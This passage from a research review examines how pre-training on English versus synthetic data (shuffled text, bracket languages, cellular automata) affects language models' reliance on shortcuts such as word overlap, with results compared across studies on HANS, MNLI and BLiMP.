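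Shuffling does more harm on some tasks, so the small losses on GLUE are due to its tasks as much as to the models. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a model must know who did the explaining to tell who "he" is. On a set of such sentences, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 62.9%. On ReCoRD, a reading test whose designers had filtered out easy cues, the F1 score fell from 73.5 to 61.1.

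The words in a sentence are often enough to suggest their order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that shuffling the input lowers scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but that little or none of the loss remains if a language model first predicts the original order. This would not help on HANS or PAWS, where the same words can form sensible sentences in different orders.

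### Embeddings that match the words

In Chiang and Lee's experiments, only the English model began fine-tuning with embeddings learned for the right words. In *Oolong*, Wu and colleagues re-initialised RoBERTa's embeddings and, in another test, gave each word a different word's embedding. After this swap, the model keeps everything it learned about English but has to learn during fine-tuning which vector now stands for which word.

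Swapping the embeddings cut MNLI accuracy from 88% to 50% or 34%, depending on the method. Further pre-training on 15 million tokens of text with the swapped embeddings brought it back up to 72%. Putting the words of the task data in random order, with the embeddings unchanged, lowered accuracy only to 82%. Losing the match between words and embeddings was thus much more damaging than losing word order, and harder to repair.

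Mismatched embeddings do not always prevent a model from learning the task. Chiang and Lee's Kannada model also had embeddings that belonged to other words, yet it reached 76.8% on QNLI, while the swapped RoBERTa stayed between 54% and 60%. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes and Chiang and Lee for about ten, which may partly explain the difference.

The semantic explanation would be hard to test by swapping embeddings. After direct fine-tuning, the swapped model has hardly learned QNLI, so its answers to copied questions would be weak evidence. After the further pre-training, it scores 82%, but by then it has partly relearned its embeddings.

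### Results from 2025 and 2026

Larger models still use the overlap shortcut after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 MNLI examples, merging contradiction and neutral into one label.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
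| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

Both models accepted more than half of the hypotheses that did not follow. By Tu and colleagues' count, a random sample of 1,000 MNLI examples would contain only about two counterexamples with full overlap, so the models had very little evidence against the shortcut. Both still scored far better than BERT, which got 0.1% on the same kind of items after Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small sample. But the two models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

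In another experiment, Gao and colleagues removed all the counterexamples. They trained LLaMA on 200 small arithmetic problems that fit two rules equally well. For example, the inputs 13 and 17 give 15, which is both the first number plus two and the second minus two. Despite its extensive pre-training, the model could not determine which rule the experimenters intended. On new items where the rules disagreed, its answers followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%.

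They then supplied the missing information in words. Their method computes the loss three times for each example: on its own ($L_0$), after a statement of the intended rule ($L_+$), and after a statement of the shortcut ($L_-$). Training minimises

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

where λ and γ set the strength of the extra terms. The minus sign means that training makes the right answer less likely after a statement of the shortcut. On the sums, accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%. On the non-entailment items of HANS, it rose only to 47.5% for LLaMA and 50.3% for Qwen, so a description of the shortcut reduced the problem without solving it.

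More recent work still finds that BERT does poorly on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI, and it scored 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap. When they trained it to discount the shortcuts their method had found, its score on those items rose to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs.

Scores from models that receive only a prompt are harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, scored 52.3% on HANS, which could result from guessing or from the shortcut. An older result suggests that examples matter for prompted models too. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, scored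 51.6% on HANS with no examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several.

The correlation also keeps appearing in new data. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that assigns the three labels by word overlap alone reached an F1 score of 57 on the unfiltered data and 40 on a version filtered to be hard.

### Which explanations survive

Sensitivity to word order is the least likely explanation for the English model's advantage on copied questions. A copy has the same words in the same order as the original, so detecting differences in order cannot help a model reject it. HANS and PAWS do require sensitivity to word order, but Sinha and colleagues' PAWS results show that a model can learn much of it in fine-tuning if the labels depend on order.

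The quantity of data cannot explain the differences between Chiang and Lee's models either. The synthetic corpora had about 100 million tokens, nearly as many as the English one, and the Nesting model still accepted 99% of the copies. The HANS and MSGS results show that quantity does matter among models pre-trained on English. There is no comparable evidence that more integers would help, and integers contain no English features for a model to learn to favour.

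Matched embeddings remain a strong candidate for what natural language adds, but they are hard to separate from word meaning. Much of a model's information about a word is in its embedding, so the Kannada model lacked both. Sinha and colleagues' results favour word meaning, but only in the limited sense of information about which words occur together, and only for performance on the standard tasks.

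Even fuller semantic knowledge does not guarantee robustness. LLaMA 3.1 has learned what "doctor" and "visited" mean, but it still followed the shortcut on most of the HANS items that contradict it. Giving a model the meaning explicitly may not help either. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on graphs of who did what to whom predicted entailment even more often than models trained on text, possibly because they had learned to count the symbols that two graphs share.

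The best-supported explanation is that pre-training on English lets a model learn the intended rule from a few counterexamples. This does not fully explain Chiang and Lee's result, because QNLI has almost no counterexamples with complete overlap. Their English model may have learned from non-answers with high overlap, or just recognised the copies as questions. Testing a model pre-trained on shuffled English could help show how much grammar matters here, since such a model has matched embeddings and learns which words occur together, but learns little about how English forms a question.

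## Synthetic data as a first stage before natural language

Chiang and Lee's models trained on integer sequences and then directly on labelled English sentences. Most current work on synthetic data adds ordinary pre-training on text between these two stages. Researchers call the short synthetic phase at the start *pre-pretraining*. A program generates the sequences, a model with random weights trains on them for perhaps 500 steps, and pre-training on text then starts from the resulting weights.

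The goal of training on synthetic data first is to reach the same performance with less natural-language text. Unlike Chiang and Lee's integer models, a model trained this way learns English before it sees any labelled examples, so any effect of the synthetic phase on fine-tuning has to last through a much longer period of training on text.

### Brackets, list operations and cellular automata

Most of the results come from three kinds of data. In the samples below, an arrow stands for the separator between a list and the answer the model has to produce.

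| Data | How the program makes a sequence | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | Opens and closes brackets of k types; every bracket has a partner, but pairs can cross | ( [ { ] ) } |
| Set | Writes a list, then the same list without repeats | 1 2 2 → 1 2 |
| Sort | Writes a list, then the same list in ascending order | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 |
| Neural cellular automaton | Writes out successive states of a changing grid | start 3702 0415 … end, start 3712 0415 … end |

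*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) introduced k-Shuffle Dyck as pre-pretraining data. At each step, the generating program either opens a bracket of a random type or closes an open one, with equal probability. The data resembles Chiang and Lee's Flat Parentheses, except that the opening and closing tokens in a pair differ.

Besides Set and Sort, the tasks in *Procedural Pretraining* include reversing a list, merging two lists without repeats (Union), and tracking the contents of a stack. The model learns to predict only the answer, not the random list before it.

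A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and a small neural network with random weights as the rule. They cut each grid into 36 patches of two cells by two. Each patch is one token, and four cells with ten possible states each give a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Every sequence has a new rule, so the model must work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to less than half their size, which removed those in which the grid barely changed.

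### The claim that brackets teach grammar

Hu and colleagues argued that pre-pretraining on brackets gives a model a bias towards grammatical structure, which later papers call a grammatical prior. Related words in a sentence can be far apart, with other related words between them, like matching brackets. Hu and colleagues proposed that good synthetic data should have this hierarchical structure and be learnable by a transformer in a way that extends to longer sequences.

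They tested this on models with 160 million parameters, using two tests in addition to the loss on web text. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The second test, verbatim retrieval, presents a short story in which somebody writes down a list of words, takes a break and reads the list again. A model that can find the first list should have a lower loss when predicting the second.

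| First stage | Loss on web text | BLiMP | Loss on retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% ± 1.1 | 3.393 ± 0.003 |
| Web text | 3.754 | 71.0% ± 0.3 | 3.354 ± 0.005 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% ± 0.7 | 3.297 ± 0.012 |
| Nested brackets only | 3.743 | 71.9% ± 0.3 | 3.338 ± 0.019 |
| Exact copies, such as 123123 | 3.792 | 71.4% ± 0.3 | 3.341 ± 0.021 |

A billion-parameter model trained on brackets and then on text matched the loss of a text-only model while using 33% fewer tokens in total, including the brackets. The researchers also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the training on text, keeping only those heads gave better results on web text and BLiMP than keeping a random half, so the later training had reused parts of the network that formed during the synthetic phase.

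These results are clearer evidence for transfer than for a prior for grammar. k-Shuffle Dyck raised BLiMP by 0.8 points, less than the spread between runs of the text-only model. Copying raised BLiMP by 0.4 points even though it increased the loss on web text. The improvement in retrieval was many times the spread.

*Procedural Pretraining* reports a larger gain on BLiMP, from 73.2% to 75.5% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but gives no spread. The synthetic data was Union, whose lists have no hierarchical structure, so the gain does not show that hierarchy transfers.

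### The same test with larger models

In September 2026, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues published a much larger test, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on each of four text mixtures, giving 12 settings. One mixture was pure web text, and the others added code and mathematics. They trained each model on 21 billion tokens of text, with or without 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck beforehand.

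The average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 settings, with a mean gain of 1.6 points across those nine. The extra training steps cannot explain this, because 500 steps on additional text changed the average by at most 0.4 points at any model size.

BLiMP scores also rose in 9 settings, but the researchers considered only one of these gains stable, meaning that it exceeded its standard deviation across the second half of training. In that setting, the benchmark average fell by 0.5 points. Retrieval improved in all 12 settings, and 7 of these gains were stable.

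In longer runs, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens of text and a 7-billion-parameter model on 75.5 billion. The synthetic phase raised the benchmark average at all 14 comparison points. The mean gain was 1.0 or 1.3 points for the smaller model, depending on the text, and 0.6 for the larger one. BLiMP scores improved at only 4 of the 14 points.

BLiMP scores were noisy in these runs, which weakens the evidence against a grammatical prior. In one run, the difference between the two models went from 3.1 points in favour of pre-pretraining to 15.5 points against it. A true gain of one point would be hard to detect in such data. Most settings also had only one run per model, and the variation between checkpoints of one run is a poor guide to the results another random seed would give.

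Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about grammar in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, using five seeds. They trained small models first on non-linguistic data and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Piano music, artificial grammars and one type of cellular automaton clearly lowered the loss on text. The best models matched the baseline with about 60% of the usual number of tokens.

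Linguistic tests showed no comparable benefit. The cellular automaton raised scores by 0.4 points without fine-tuning (95% interval −0.2 to 1.1) and by 0.7 points after fine-tuning (−0.8 to 2.0). Tests of syntax alone did not improve by more than two points. An extra first stage of English Wikipedia raised scores by 1.2 points without fine-tuning and lowered the loss much more than any non-linguistic data did.

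Veitsman and colleagues also measured how far the attention weights moved during training on text. The less they moved, the lower the loss, with a correlation of 0.96 across the types of data. This fits the idea that the synthetic phase puts the weights closer to the values they reach after training on text, but it does not show which abilities, if any, the model carries over from that phase.

### Is retrieval the skill that transfers?

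Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the synthetic phase teaches a model to find a particular earlier position in a long sequence. The model has to find an open bracket before it can close one, and it has to look up the same part of the previous grid to predict a cell. The largest gain among their four benchmark categories was on predicting the last word of a passage, which usually requires information from earlier in the passage.

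They tested the idea by comparing four kinds of synthetic data in models with 3 billion parameters. MP-Struct Core is a bracket language with extra markers showing which brackets belong together. The table gives changes relative to a model trained only on text, averaged over the four text mixtures. A negative change in retrieval loss is an improvement.

| Synthetic data | Benchmark average | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
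|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Set lowered the score by 7.2 points. To remove repeats, a model only has to know whether a number has occurred before. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Set fails because the model never has to find where the number occurred.

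But Set made both retrieval and BLiMP worse, and the other three kinds of data improved both, so this comparison does not separate a retrieval skill from a grammatical one. Set seems to have damaged the model in general, possibly because the model was trained on it for too long. The 500 steps amount to about a billion tokens, while *Procedural Pretraining* used a few million. It found that Set improved later training on text and code, and helped most when the model had learned the task only moderately well.

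Other results fit the retrieval explanation poorly. *Procedural Pretraining* tests retrieval directly in very small transformers, which read 30 key-value pairs and then have to give the value for one key. Without a synthetic phase, they scored 11%. Pre-training on nested brackets of four types raised the score to 98%, but pre-training on crossing brackets of four types lowered it to 7%. Set raised it to 89% when the researchers transferred only the attention layers, so pre-training on Set can evidently make those layers better at retrieval.

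In the larger models, the sizes of the benchmark gains and the retrieval improvements don't match well either. When Yamaguchi and colleagues increased the share of mathematics in one mixture from 1.3% to 17%, the benchmark gain stayed at about 2 points, while the retrieval improvement shrank from 0.073 to 0.024. The largest retrieval improvement in any of the 12 settings, 0.115, came from the control that ran 500 extra steps on ordinary text.

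If the skill is retrieval, it should depend mainly on the attention layers, because only attention moves information between positions. Lee and colleagues found that these layers carried most of the benefit of pre-training on cellular automata. In *Procedural Pretraining*, however, transferring only the layers that process each position separately worked best for natural language. Retrieval remains a better-supported explanation than grammar, but the evidence for it is a correlation with several exceptions.

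### Matched compute and better starting weights

In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, questioned whether the synthetic phase helps at all. Most earlier studies added it to a fixed amount of text, so the model with the synthetic phase also had more computation. Stern and colleagues instead fixed the total computation $C$ and spent a share $\alpha$ of it on the synthetic phase:

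$$C = \underbrace{\alpha C}_{\text{synthetic phase}} + \underbrace{(1-\alpha)C}_{\text{text}}$$

The experiments used brackets, cellular automata, computer code, and a new synthetic language in which names have to be looked up. Making 1%, 5% or in some cases 10% of the training tokens synthetic did not give a lower loss on held-out web text than training only on text. This held even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, where repeating the same text was more useful than any of the synthetic data. It also held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, 1% of them synthetic. That model did no better on 22 benchmarks either.

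A few benchmark results at the smallest budgets were exceptions. The new synthetic language raised the BLiMP score from 72.1% to 73.1% in one setting. In another, both it and code improved the benchmark average, but a first phase of ordinary web text did about as well.

Stern and colleagues' most damaging result for earlier work concerns a model's initial weights. They repeated an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a model with 400 million parameters trains on cellular automata and then on about 9 billion tokens of text. With the original settings, the synthetic phase lowered perplexity by 5.4%, less than the 8.6% that Lee and colleagues report for their best model of this size. With those settings, the initial embeddings came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When Stern and colleagues reduced the standard deviation to 0.02, the perplexity of the text-only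 model fell by 9.0%, and the synthetic phase no longer made any difference.

When a baseline is badly initialised, a gain over it may come from repairing the initialisation. Wu, Li and Liang's 2022 experiments with rescaled random weights also suggested this. Lee and colleagues argue that their gains are not an artefact of initialisation, because the advantage persisted in models with up to 3 billion parameters and over 98 billion tokens of text. But initialisation could still explain the gains, since a poor one could also hold back a baseline for a long time.

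Synthetic data still helped somewhat with the better initialisation. When Stern and colleagues added a synthetic phase before training on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and cellular automata lowered the loss of a 336-million-parameter model. With 1 billion tokens of text and the best initialisation, there was no longer a benefit.

Stern and colleagues also criticise the usual control, in which the first phase consists of extra text. Earlier studies reset the optimiser and restarted the learning-rate schedule between the phases, as they did for synthetic data. The reset serves no purpose when both phases are text, and Stern and colleagues found that it worsened the control's performance. This makes Lee and colleagues' finding that 164 million tokens of cellular automata were more useful than 1.6 billion tokens of extra text less certain.

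### What the model forgets

Stern and colleagues kept measuring the loss on the synthetic data after training switched to text, to see whether the models retained what they had learned. The loss fell during the synthetic phase and began to rise as soon as the text started. In other runs, they spread the same amount of synthetic data throughout training, as 5% of every batch. Those models kept improving on the synthetic data, but their loss on text was not significantly better in all cases.

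A model can lose the ability to predict brackets and still keep the circuitry that it developed for them. Once brackets no longer appear in the training data, training lowers the probability that the model gives to bracket tokens, and this alone would raise the loss on brackets. Stern and colleagues reply that the loss on computer code also rose, although many of the tokens in code also occur in ordinary text. This suggests that the model lost more than the token probabilities, but it may still have kept some of the circuitry.

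The evidence from Hu and colleagues is more direct, since the attention heads that mattered for brackets still mattered after training on text. But their model was trained on far less text, about 665 million tokens, so the two findings may describe different stages of the same process. Removing heads at intervals during a long training run would show whether their special role fades.

### Where the two studies conflict

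The designs differ in several ways that affect the comparison.

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Synthetic phase comes on top of the text | Synthetic phase mostly replaces some of the text |
| Main measure | Ten benchmarks | Loss on held-out web text |
| Largest runs | 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens; 7 billion on 75.5 billion | 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens |
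| Initialisation | One scheme throughout | Several schemes compared, best one used |
| Runs per result | Usually one | Three |

The extra computation explains little of the disagreement. The brackets that Yamaguchi and colleagues used add about 5% to a run of 21 billion tokens and 1% to one of 100 billion. In one long run, the model with the synthetic phase averaged 62.3 on the benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of text, while the text-only model reached 62.0 after 84 billion. Even counting its billion synthetic tokens, the first model used about 20 billion fewer, which would be a clear advantage at matched compute.

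The choice of measure could explain more of the disagreement. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not claim a lower loss on held-out text. A model that uses distant context slightly better might score higher on reading tests while its average loss hardly changes, in which case both studies would be right about what they mainly measured.

But Stern and colleagues also ran benchmarks, and those results do conflict with the results of Yamaguchi and colleagues. Stern and colleagues' 881-million-parameter model gained nothing from brackets, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models gained 1.4 points on average. The models are close in size, and both studies used tens of billions of tokens of text. Initialisation is the most obvious possible explanation, because only one study varied it. But the studies also used different text and benchmarks, and those choices could account for a gain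 of only one or two points. Repeating the runs of Yamaguchi and colleagues with a second initialisation scheme would be the most informative next step.

The size of the training run could also matter. The largest run by Stern and colleagues used about a seventh as much computation as the 3-billion-parameter run on 100 billion tokens, by the usual estimate that computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. They found no sign that the synthetic phase becomes more useful as computing budgets grow, but they fitted that trend to much smaller runs.

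For now, the reported savings in training text are more doubtful than the benchmark gains, because most of the savings rest on loss comparisons that use a single initialisation.

### Noisy text and misleading text

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a benefit that sounds similar to resistance to shortcuts. They generated the synthetic sequences with 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. They then replaced a share of the natural training text with random tokens and measured the loss on clean text.

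With 15% noise, a billion-parameter model trained first on synthetic data needed 49% fewer tokens of text to match the loss of a text-only model trained on equally noisy data. Counting the synthetic phase would reduce the saving to about 45%. In smaller models, the reduction in loss rose from 0.026 without noise to 0.052 when half the data were noise. The benefit also appeared on naturally low-quality web text. The baseline used one initialisation here too, so some of the gain may have the same source as in the cellular automata experiment.

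To find out how the models handled noise, the researchers measured how much attention the corrupted tokens paid to each other. If $Q$ is the set of corrupted positions, $K(q)$ the corrupted positions that position $q$ can attend to, and $a_{qk}$ the attention weight from $q$ to $k$, the measure is

$$r_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\;\sum_{k \in K(q)} a_{qk}$$

A high value means the model is using noise to predict noise. The value rose during training in text-only models. Models with the synthetic phase started higher but soon fell below the text-only models. They learned to ignore noise faster from the noisy text itself, not beforehand in the synthetic phase.

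Robustness to noise is not evidence that a model resists shortcuts. A model lowers its loss by ignoring random tokens because they don't help predict other tokens, but a spurious correlation does help on the training data, so the model benefits from using it. In QNLI, for example, nearly every sentence that repeats all the words of the question also answers it. A model that is better at separating structure from noise should treat that pattern as structure, and might even learn it sooner.

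None of these experiments on pre-pretraining measured reliance on shortcuts. *Procedural Pretraining* cites avoiding "semantic shortcuts" as a motivation for using abstract data, but does not test whether its models avoid them. It reports that the advantage persisted after fine-tuning on GLUE, but a better score on a standard test set could come from a better shortcut. BLiMP does not measure this reliance either, because it involves no labelled training data from which a model could learn a spurious cue.

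Yamaguchi and colleagues have released pairs of models that differ only in the synthetic phase. Researchers could run a simple test by fine-tuning both models in a pair on MNLI or QNLI and comparing them on HANS or on copied questions.

The difference could go in either direction and is probably small. The overlap shortcut requires finding an earlier copy of a token, so under the token-matching hypothesis a retrieval skill could make the shortcut easier to learn. But after 21 billion tokens of text, a text-only model can match tokens too. The synthetic phase may instead act like extra text, which makes models quicker to favour grammar over surface cues. However, the long-run saving described above is equivalent to about a third more text, whereas Warstadt and colleagues compared models whose pre-training text differed by factors of ten or more.

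A small difference would take many fine-tuning runs to detect, because scores on HANS vary so widely from one run to the next.
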